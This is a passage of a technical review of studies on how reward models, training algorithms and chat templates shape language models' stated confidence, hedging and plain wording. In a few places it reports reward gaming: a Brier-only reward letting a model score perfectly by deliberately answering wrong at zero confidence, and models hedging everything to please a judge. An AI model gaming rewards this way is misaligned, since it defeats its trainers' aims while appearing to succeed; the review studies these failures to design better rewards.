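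The labels themselves were far less lopsided. In the four preference datasets behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. Labellers disliked hedges but did not favour strengtheners. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones.

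This points to the labels as a source of the bias, because the data is already skewed against hedges before anyone trains a reward model or runs reinforcement learning. The reward model also ranks plain answers highest, as the labellers did. If it simply favoured confidence, answers with strengtheners should have ranked highest. Zhou and colleagues add that DPO would face the same problem, since it learns from the same kind of pairs.

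The size of the effect is harder to explain. If labellers picked plain answers 55% of the time, the expected reward gap would be only 0.2, about a thirtieth of the gap the reward model showed. The test probably exaggerated the gap because the replies contained no answer, which left the reward model little to score except the marker.

The labels also don't show that labellers rejected answers because of the hedging itself. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine assistants, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time. If the answers in the preference datasets followed the same pattern, a labeller who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected hedged answers more often.

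Penalizing hedges is enough to make an assistant use strengtheners more often than hedges. Suppose a base model writes two hedged answers for every strengthened one, and the strengthened answer scores 2.68 higher, as in the OpenAssistant scores. Christian and colleagues use a version of the ideal-training formula in which β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it. With a β of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a strengthened answer over a hedged one by exp(0.5 × 2.68), or 3.8. The tuned model then writes almost two strengthened answers for every hedged one, although plain answers gain even more.

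An assistant that merely drops its hedges will also sound confident to most readers. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 participants, people relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when its opening was plain or expressed certainty, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

Newer data suggest that labellers may reward features they did not intend to reward. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people, who had first said how much they valued seven qualities, including factual accuracy. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual signs of the seven qualities. People who said they valued a quality highly did not give higher ratings to answers with more textual signs of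 it. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Hosking and colleagues in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were. A labeller who wants the truth could therefore still favour the more assertive answer.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

If hedged answers tend to be worse, a test for bias has to keep the answer fixed and change only the stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using pairs from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They told the reward model that answers would carry a confidence score from 0 to 10, then added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each one. High scores were 7 to 10 and low scores were 0 to 3.

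When two copies of one answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. Differences in quality can't explain this preference, since the copies were otherwise identical. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before. A model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model, showed the same bias.

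This result concerns numerical scores, though, and a reward model may react differently to "Confidence: 9" than to "certainly". Ordinary preference data rarely contain such scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so the bias must come from something more general. The model may have learned to prefer confidence, or it may be treating a high number as a good grade. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with the words "low", "medium" and "high" because they had found that some reward models favour particular numbers.

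Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, both built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. In the first, PPO-M, they retrain the reward model before using it. Each preference pair becomes four texts: the chosen answer with a high and a low score, and the rejected answer with a high and a low score. The extra training minimises

loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

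where R is the reward and σ converts a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers, and the second to prefer low confidence on bad ones. The method needs no new labels because "chosen" stands in for "good".

The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r for the rest, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards:

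adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence here runs from 0 to 1. If the average reward is 1.0 and an answer earns 1.5, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 1.9, and stating 10% lowers it to 1.1. If the answer earns only 0.5, stating 90% confidence lowers its reward to 0.1, and stating 10% raises it to 0.9.

The table shows expected calibration error for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. SciQ contains science questions, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

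| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers only | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 |
| PPO with requests for confidence, ordinary reward model | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 |
| PPO-M | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 |
| PPO-C | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.349 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative pair because the two runs used the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, and differed only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model cut the error by almost half on CommonsenseQA and by more than two-thirds on SciQ. This is good evidence that PPO passes the reward model's bias on to the assistant, and that it can pass on a better preference just as readily.

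Ordinary PPO did less harm than the explanation predicts. Leng and colleagues found that models trained with PPO or DPO mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while their fine-tuned predecessors used more of the scale. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell after ordinary PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons they report, although they write that it worsens calibration. On CommonsenseQA, calibration improved because accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, while average stated confidence rose only from about 93% to 94%, assuming nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence.

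The remedies can also reduce calibration error without making stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C brought the general level of confidence close to the model's accuracy, but AUC was 0.584, compared with 0.582 after ordinary PPO.

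### Do newer reward models still penalise hedges?

They do. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, an updated version of the earlier test. They took questions with known answers and compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". In their view, a reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible replies in this order:

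right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The models' scores departed from this order in two ways. First, hedging the right answer made the models score it above a direct wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On a multiple-choice set of school maths problems, the leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Second, the models generally scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. One exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

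Accuracy fell least, by 9.4 points, for the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The other four models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points. The OpenAssistant model was often close to guessing on these questions, so its accuracy had less room to fall, and the larger drops in the other models don't mean that reward models have come to penalize hedges more.

Fein and colleagues did not compare hedged answers with answers that had an equally long confident opening, such as "I'm completely certain that the answer is ...". In the OpenAssistant scores, answers with confident openings scored 3.21 points below plain answers, and hedged answers scored 5.89 points below them. Some of the penalty for hedging may therefore apply to any preamble, whatever it conveys.

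They apply their correction to a trained reward model. They average its internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and use the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. Before the model computes a reward, they subtract the component of the answer's activations along that direction. This reduced the average drop from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at about 70%.

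The corrected models preferred hedges selectively. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had originally almost always preferred the direct version of a right answer, both on questions it could otherwise judge correctly (99.7%) and on those it got wrong (98.6%). After the correction, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. The model apparently had some information about which questions it could judge, but the penalty on hedges had masked it.

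To check the method on other material, Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases from RewardBench 2 in which the correction had changed a model's choice. GPT-5.1 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how much uncertainty it expressed. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, so the direction captures at least some real expression of doubt. But the team did not train an assistant on the corrected rewards, so we don't know whether its hedging would improve.

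### When the reward pays for calibrated confidence

Overconfidence can also arise without any human labels. Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rule does not encourage models to express doubt, because a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer and admitting ignorance scores the same as a confident mistake.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the rule. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness:

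reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

This reward makes honesty the best policy. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q equals p. At that point it comes to p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, for instance, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20.

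Damani and colleagues trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B with the plain correctness reward and another with RLCR. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that the model often had good reason for doubt. They tested both models on these questions and on six other datasets.

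| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration error of 0.37 under the correctness reward is what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence every time and being right 63% of the time. The base model was also badly calibrated, so reinforcement learning did not cause the whole problem, but it did make calibration worse on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed. In a separate run on maths problems, the calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, with almost the same accuracy.

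RLCR also prompts the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number, which might have explained the gain. Damani and colleagues therefore gave the same prompt to the model trained only for correctness, and its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the discussion. This matters for interpreting Sun and colleagues' result with search agents, because prompting a model to mention doubt more often is easier than getting it to doubt the answers that are likely to be wrong.

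Some similar-looking rewards fail badly. If the reward is the Brier score alone, the model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with this reward, accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four of their datasets (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026). The same happened with a logarithmic score.

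Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR makes giving up on hard questions more rewarding than trying to answer them. If a model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. For a question with a 30% chance, trying and reporting that chance earns −0.12 on average, while replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy on the hardest questions was 9.6% under the doubled penalty, compared with 20.3% under the original RLCR reward and 21.0% under the correctness reward. The doubled penalty did little damage on one maths dataset but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another.

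Tan and colleagues worked out the general conditions a reward must meet to be safe. The reward for a right answer must rise with stated confidence, and the reward for a wrong one must fall. Stating the true probability must give the highest expected reward, and that expected reward must rise as the model becomes more likely to be right. Many formulas meet these conditions, and some punish overconfidence more than others. The correctness reward meets them only weakly because it ignores confidence. Among the safe rewards they tested, it generally produced the most overconfident models.

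These experiments count against DeVilling's term "structural", at least if it means that reinforcement learning itself must produce overconfidence. *The Polite Liar* proposes rewarding justified confidence, which assumes that a different reward would work. But RLCR depends on questions whose answers a program can check, and it trains the model to state its confidence as a number rather than in ordinary prose. Scoring "probably" in a summary of conflicting web pages is much harder, because nobody may know the right level of doubt.

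Other rewards and labels can favour hedges in prose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, limits hedging to stop the model from pleasing its judge by hedging everything. It sets an allowance of hedges based on the caption's length, then multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra "possibly" or "appears", so five extra hedges cut the reward by about 39%. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a labelling prompt that tells a language model to assess whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, and to count words like "probably" as signs of uncertainty. AI judges often score hedged answers lower, but instructions like these can lead them to reward well-placed hedges.

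### A case where the algorithm matters

In one study, changing the learning algorithm changed the outcome even though the reward stayed the same. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that disturbing a particular gene in an experiment would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, which encourages honest probabilities.

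The two models were about equally accurate, but the calibration error was 0.038 with PPO and 0.292 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. When Bereket and Leskovec left out the division, GRPO's calibration error fell to 0.036.

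For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model samples two predictions, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% prediction earns 0.25 more than the other. If it doesn't, the 90% prediction earns 1.10 less. Weighted by their chances, the gain of 0.20 and the loss of 0.22 almost cancel, as they should, because both predictions are ten points off. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size. The 90% prediction then earns more four times out of five, and the gap is no larger when it earns less, so training pushes the model toward higher confidence. This distortion grows as the model's predictions become more extreme.

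Tan and colleagues left this division out of their training. A developer can include or omit it whether the reward comes from human labels, a written constitution or a program that checks answers, so two models trained on the same principles and data could still differ in how confident they sound.

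## How reward models score jargon, vagueness and plain language

Researchers have studied accessible wording much less than confident wording, partly because accessibility is harder to measure. One answer is more accessible than another if it conveys the same content but takes less effort or specialist knowledge to read. Studies usually measure this through readability scores, technical vocabulary, structure (such as headings and lists) and length. Comparisons have to hold the content fixed, because leaving things out also makes an answer easier to read.

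The best-known readability score is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), the main study of these preferences, compares a plain sentence with a jargon version. The plain sentence, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight", has a reading grade level of about 8. The jargon version, which says physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization", has a grade level of about 30.

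The Flesch-Kincaid formula counts syllables but doesn't measure whether readers know the words. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) warns that using the formula as a reward or filter can penalise texts for the vocabulary of their subject. *RephQA* (2025), a study of public health answers, uses it as a reward, combined with the share of professional terms.

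Language models can also rate readability, and *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found that their ratings match human ones better than most other measures do. But their ratings can contradict the classical readability formulas. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applied both to abstracts from a large AI conference. By the formulas, the abstracts became steadily harder to read between 1987 and 2024. Six language models rated their readability as roughly constant until 2022 and much higher afterwards, when AI writing assistants became available. Whether a model's writing counts as accessible therefore depends on who or what measures it.

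### Pairs that differ in one feature

To isolate a feature such as jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer with more jargon, then rewrote the jargon version in plain language. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, because a reward model's scores might otherwise have reflected other changes that GPT-4o makes when it rewrites text.

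They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The two measures are

skew = pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority / all pairs

"Miscalibration" here has nothing to do with stated confidence. It is simply a rate of disagreement with people.

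For the exercise example, there are four possible outcomes:

| Reward model prefers | Most people prefer | Adds to skew | Adds to miscalibration | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Plain | Yes | Yes | The model rewards technical wording that readers don't want |
| Jargon | Jargon | Yes | No | The model shares the readers' preference |
| Plain | Plain | No | No | The model shares the readers' preference |
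| Plain | Jargon | No | Yes | The model marks down wording that readers want |

The example also shows how hard it is to keep the content fixed. "Lipolysis" is the breakdown of fat, a mechanism that the plain sentence doesn't mention, so a preference for the jargon version could be a preference for the extra detail.

### What the reward models preferred

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. Averaged over the five features, the models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

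The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. People liked structure about as much, so miscalibration was only about 15%. The appendix repeats the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a slip, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs did not test what they were meant to. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time.

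Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness, but the models did not favour jargon. They chose it in 47.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected if jargon made no difference, while people disliked it and chose it in only 20.9%.

The miscalibration figure for jargon is less informative than it looks. Given those two percentages, a model whose choices were unrelated to people's would still conflict with them in 49% of pairs. The human labels are also noisy, since the reported agreement rate implies that all three people agreed on only about a third of the jargon pairs. Three people who each picked jargon 30% of the time, regardless of the pair, would agree at least that often. The gap between 47.5% and 20.9% is more reliable than the miscalibration figure.

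Vagueness needs separate treatment because the two answers in each pair differ in content. GPT-4o wrote one answer that touched on many aspects of a topic and another that explained one aspect in depth. The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time. A vague answer can be easy to read but tell the reader less, so preferring vagueness is not the same as preferring accessible writing. The researchers labelled these pairs themselves because the questions were about language-processing research, and they knew what they were testing for.

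### Where the preferences come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same preferences in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data. When only one of two answers was a list, the list was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that training can magnify small imbalances like these into strong preferences.

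That fits the results for structure better than those for jargon. The models chose jargon less often than the labellers of their training data did, and the people in the experiment chose it far less often than either. A likely reason, which the researchers also suggest, is that features occur together in ordinary data. An answer with technical terms may also be more expert, so a labeller who rewards the expertise also rewards the terms. People who see jargon added to an otherwise similar answer have no such reason to choose it.

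A correlation in the training data can't prove that the data caused the preference, so the researchers also changed the data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged and still labeled it as preferred. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. For jargon and structure, they also mixed in some ordinary examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

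| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Scores on RewardBench barely changed after the retraining. The intervals for jargon and vagueness exclude zero on both measures. The retraining probably overcorrected on structure, where the models already agreed with people.

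The models may have learned only to avoid jargon, without learning when it is appropriate. In the new pairs, the version with added jargon always loses, even when a specialist asked the question. The results fit this reading. If a model's choices had no relation to people's on any particular pair, cutting its skew by 25.8 points would still reduce miscalibration by 15 points, close to the 17 observed.

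This experiment is evidence about data because the pairs changed while the architecture and the type of training stayed the same. It doesn't show whether the training method matters, since every run used the same method. The new labels also aren't human feedback in the usual sense, because a rule fixed in advance decided that the version with jargon loses. A constitution with a principle against needless jargon, or a similar line in the guidelines for human workers, could produce much the same pairs. A reward model receives only the pairs, so it would learn the same thing from all three. The study reports no control run with the same amount of extra training on unaltered pairs, and it trains no assistant on the corrected rewards.

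Different collections of human labels also favour different styles. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored three of them for how strongly they favour various traits, with zero meaning no preference:

| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More formal language | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

PRISM's labels favour formal language the most and structured formatting the least. Two developers who both use RLHF could get assistants with noticeably different styles just by choosing different datasets.

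What labellers are asked may matter too. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) suggests that labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, depend less on formatting because they average separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. In other datasets, labellers judge only which answer is better overall. A rubric reproduced in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) has separate scores for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, so a developer could choose how much weight to give each.

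Correcting a reward model's preference through its training data can overshoot. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to an average of 477. The older OpenAssistant reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong one more often when the correct one was padded. Several newer models did so less often with padding than without. Fein and colleagues link this drop to training data curated to remove the preference for length, but the newer models also have different base models, which may explain part of it.

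### AI judges and answer engines

Language models may reward difficult prose when they act as judges. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compared ChatGPT's quality scores for 99,277 journal articles with scores from British experts. ChatGPT, which saw only titles and abstracts, gave significantly higher scores to abstracts that were harder to read, as measured by Flesch–Kincaid grade, in 23 of 34 fields. The expert scores showed the same pattern in only nine. However, most of the expert scores were departmental averages, which weakens any correlation. Harder words may also accompany technical methods that ChatGPT values for other reasons.

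Most of the effect disappears when the content stays fixed. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers twice, once with a broad, sophisticated vocabulary and once with a narrower one. Six models then reviewed both versions, and none significantly preferred either. Depending on the model, the number of papers that scored higher with the richer vocabulary was 0.9 to 1.3 times the number that scored higher with the plainer one. The same ratio for confident over hedged rewrites ranged from 1.3 to 7.0. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, but this comparison between companies is confounded.

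The hedging rewrites differed more strongly than the vocabulary rewrites. The hedged papers had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the confident ones 0.8, while the two vocabulary versions differed by only about half a grade on another readability formula. The gap between the two exercise sentences is much larger, so heavy jargon might still affect the scores. The models could detect the vocabulary difference, though. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of them to give substantial weight to style, all three favoured the version with richer vocabulary, by ratios of 2.2 to 6.8.

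Answer engines, which search the web and write a reply from what they find, respond more to structure than to wording. In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) gave three models fixed sets of election web pages and rewrote one page at a time to promote a party. They used three measures of how prominently that party featured in the answers. Reorganising the page produced a significant gain in all nine combinations of model and measure, while changing its wording did so in only two. The wording category averages simpler language with more technical language, so opposite effects could cancel out. Still, the result agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that a web page's readability did not correlate with whether models followed it. The measures show how much a model writes about a party, not whether it treats the page as trustworthy.

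### The style of base and tuned models

AI assistants don't always write accessibly. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that AI-written short summaries of scientific papers were harder to read than both human-written summaries and the original abstracts on all seven readability formulas it used.

Human feedback may be one reason language models overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The tuned model used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, and the base model 4 times. They also showed people pairs of abstracts, one with many of the words the tuned model favoured and one with few. People chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

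Juzek and Ward call this result highly significant, but their main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between items, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. With that error, 52.4% is too close to 50% to rule out chance. Tuning clearly changed the vocabulary, but the evidence that labellers' preferences caused the change is weak.

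Tuning doesn't always add structure. In a small test in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 28 formatting features, such as headings and lists, across ten essays, while the tuned version used five.

None of these studies compares RLHF with constitution-based training on accessibility. In the closest one, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 16 models continue human-written texts and measured the drift in style. They included Claude models partly because Anthropic uses a constitution. In English, the Claude models were mixed in with GPT and Gemini models instead of forming their own group. However, the study measured broad features of style, such as how narrative or informational a text is, rather than accessibility itself. The comparison is also confounded, so it could hide a real effect of the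 constitution. By contrast, replacing a short system prompt with ChatGPT's long one changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's English style so much that it resembled newer OpenAI models more than it resembled itself with the short prompt.

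## The same model before and after post-training, with and without the chat format

Comparing one model before and after post-training rules out the pretraining text as the cause of any difference, because both versions share it. The difference must come from post-training or from how researchers prompt the two versions. Researchers usually put a tuned model's questions in a chat template and give a base model plain text, so a simple before-and-after comparison changes both the weights and the format.

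The design also needs public base weights, which limits it to open models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the companies' own reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Calibration error in three conditions

Base models tend to be well calibrated, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer to a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would reduce the penalty, so pretraining should remove the mismatch, provided the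 model can predict how likely it is to give that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, while many tuned models were overconfident.

To separate the effect of the tuned weights from that of the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU to six open models in three conditions: the base model with plain text, the tuned model with the same plain text, and the tuned model with its chat template. The table shows the expected calibration error, calculated from the probability the model gave each answer letter.

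| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, tuning raised the error by 13.1 percentage points and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template, but the models' confidence rose more than their accuracy.

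The effects vary widely between models. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, account for two-thirds of the average effect of tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the template added almost as much as tuning (4.9 points versus 5.1), and for Llama 3.1 70B it added slightly more. The template figure also includes the effect of a small change in wording, since the plain prompt introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" while the chat prompt was an instruction to answer one.

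The results are more mixed when researchers ask a model for its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for every answer option, using the probability of "true", a percentage and the scale of phrases. Tuning raised the error in all 18 combinations of model and method. Adding the template raised it further in 12 and lowered it in six. The template had distorted Llama 3.1 8B's answer probabilities more than any other model's, but it cut the error of that model's stated percentages from 0.649 to 0.513.

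Some models also had little room to get worse. Only one option in four is right, so a model that assigns 100% confidence to every option has an error of 0.75. The tuned version of Gemma 3 4B already had an error of 0.713 for percentages without the template, and adding the template did not change that.

### Other behaviours split differently

Three other studies used the same conditions to measure different behaviours. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) asked eight pairs of base and tuned models about themselves and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and claims of experience such as "I feel". *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens the model gave an average probability of at least 95%. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) asked for the areas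 of 100 places and counted an answer as right if it was within 5%.

| Behaviour | Study | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers, eight models | Maczan | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience, eight models | Maczan | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Confident errors, Mistral 7B | Huang and colleagues | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Confident errors, Llama 3 8B | Huang and colleagues | 18 | 108 | 637 |
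| Confident errors, Qwen3 8B | Huang and colleagues | 92 | 378 | 924 |
| Correct areas, Gemma 3 27B | Khalil and Mourad | 88% | 58% | 59% |

The template made almost no difference to how well Gemma 3 27B recalled areas, but it accounted for about two-fifths of the rise in disclaimers. In plain text, the tuned models claimed to have experiences nearly three times as often as the base models did, but the template more than reversed that increase. Somebody who compared only the base model with the finished chat model would see a fall from 5.5% to 1% and would probably conclude that tuning had taught the model not to make such claims.

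Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their conclusion that the weights account for most of the increase in confident errors. For Llama 3 8B, tuning the weights added 90 errors and the template added 529. Even as ratios, the two effects are about equal, since tuning multiplied the errors by six and the template multiplied them by about six again. For the other two models, tuning multiplied the errors by more than the template did, but in counts the template accounts for about half of the increase in Mistral and two-thirds in Qwen.

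The broad pattern in these counts is probably real, because it agrees with the calibration results, but the exact ratios are unreliable. The base models' prompts included two worked examples before each question, and the prompts for the tuned models without the template included none, although Huang and colleagues describe the prompts as identical. Some of their figures also conflict between tables. The Llama 3.1 8B base model has 38 confident errors in one table and 63 in another, and Mistral 7B's accuracy falls after tuning in one table and rises in another.

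### What a base model with the template would add

None of these four studies tested a base model with the chat template, so their results don't show whether the template affects any model or only one that has learned to respond to it.

The published results for Llama 3.1 8B are compatible with two explanations of the tuned model's extra 0.049 of calibration error with the template. If the base model's error were 0.066 both with and without the template, the template would have no effect by itself, and the extra error would come from something the tuned model learned about the template during post-training. If the base model's error instead rose from 0.066 to 0.115 with the template, the template would add 0.049 to both the base and tuned models.

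The effect of tuning is uncertain for the same reason. Tuning added 0.051 in plain text, but people use these models in the chat format. In that format, tuning would add 0.100 if the chat format has no effect on the base model, and 0.051 if it affects both versions equally.

Researchers have a practical reason for leaving this condition out. A chat template contains special markers that a base model may never have learned. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base chat-formatted prompts, and the model produced gibberish. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues needed only the probabilities of four letters, so they could still have calculated an error, but it would be hard to interpret if the model couldn't parse its prompt. A plain transcript with the labels "User" and "Assistant" might be a fairer test.

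*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) covers the full set of conditions for another measure, agreement with a reference ordering. It tested base and tuned Qwen2.5 models with both plain and chat prompts. Tuned models agreed more than base models at every size and in both formats. The margin depended on the format and was much larger with the chat template for the tuned 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models.

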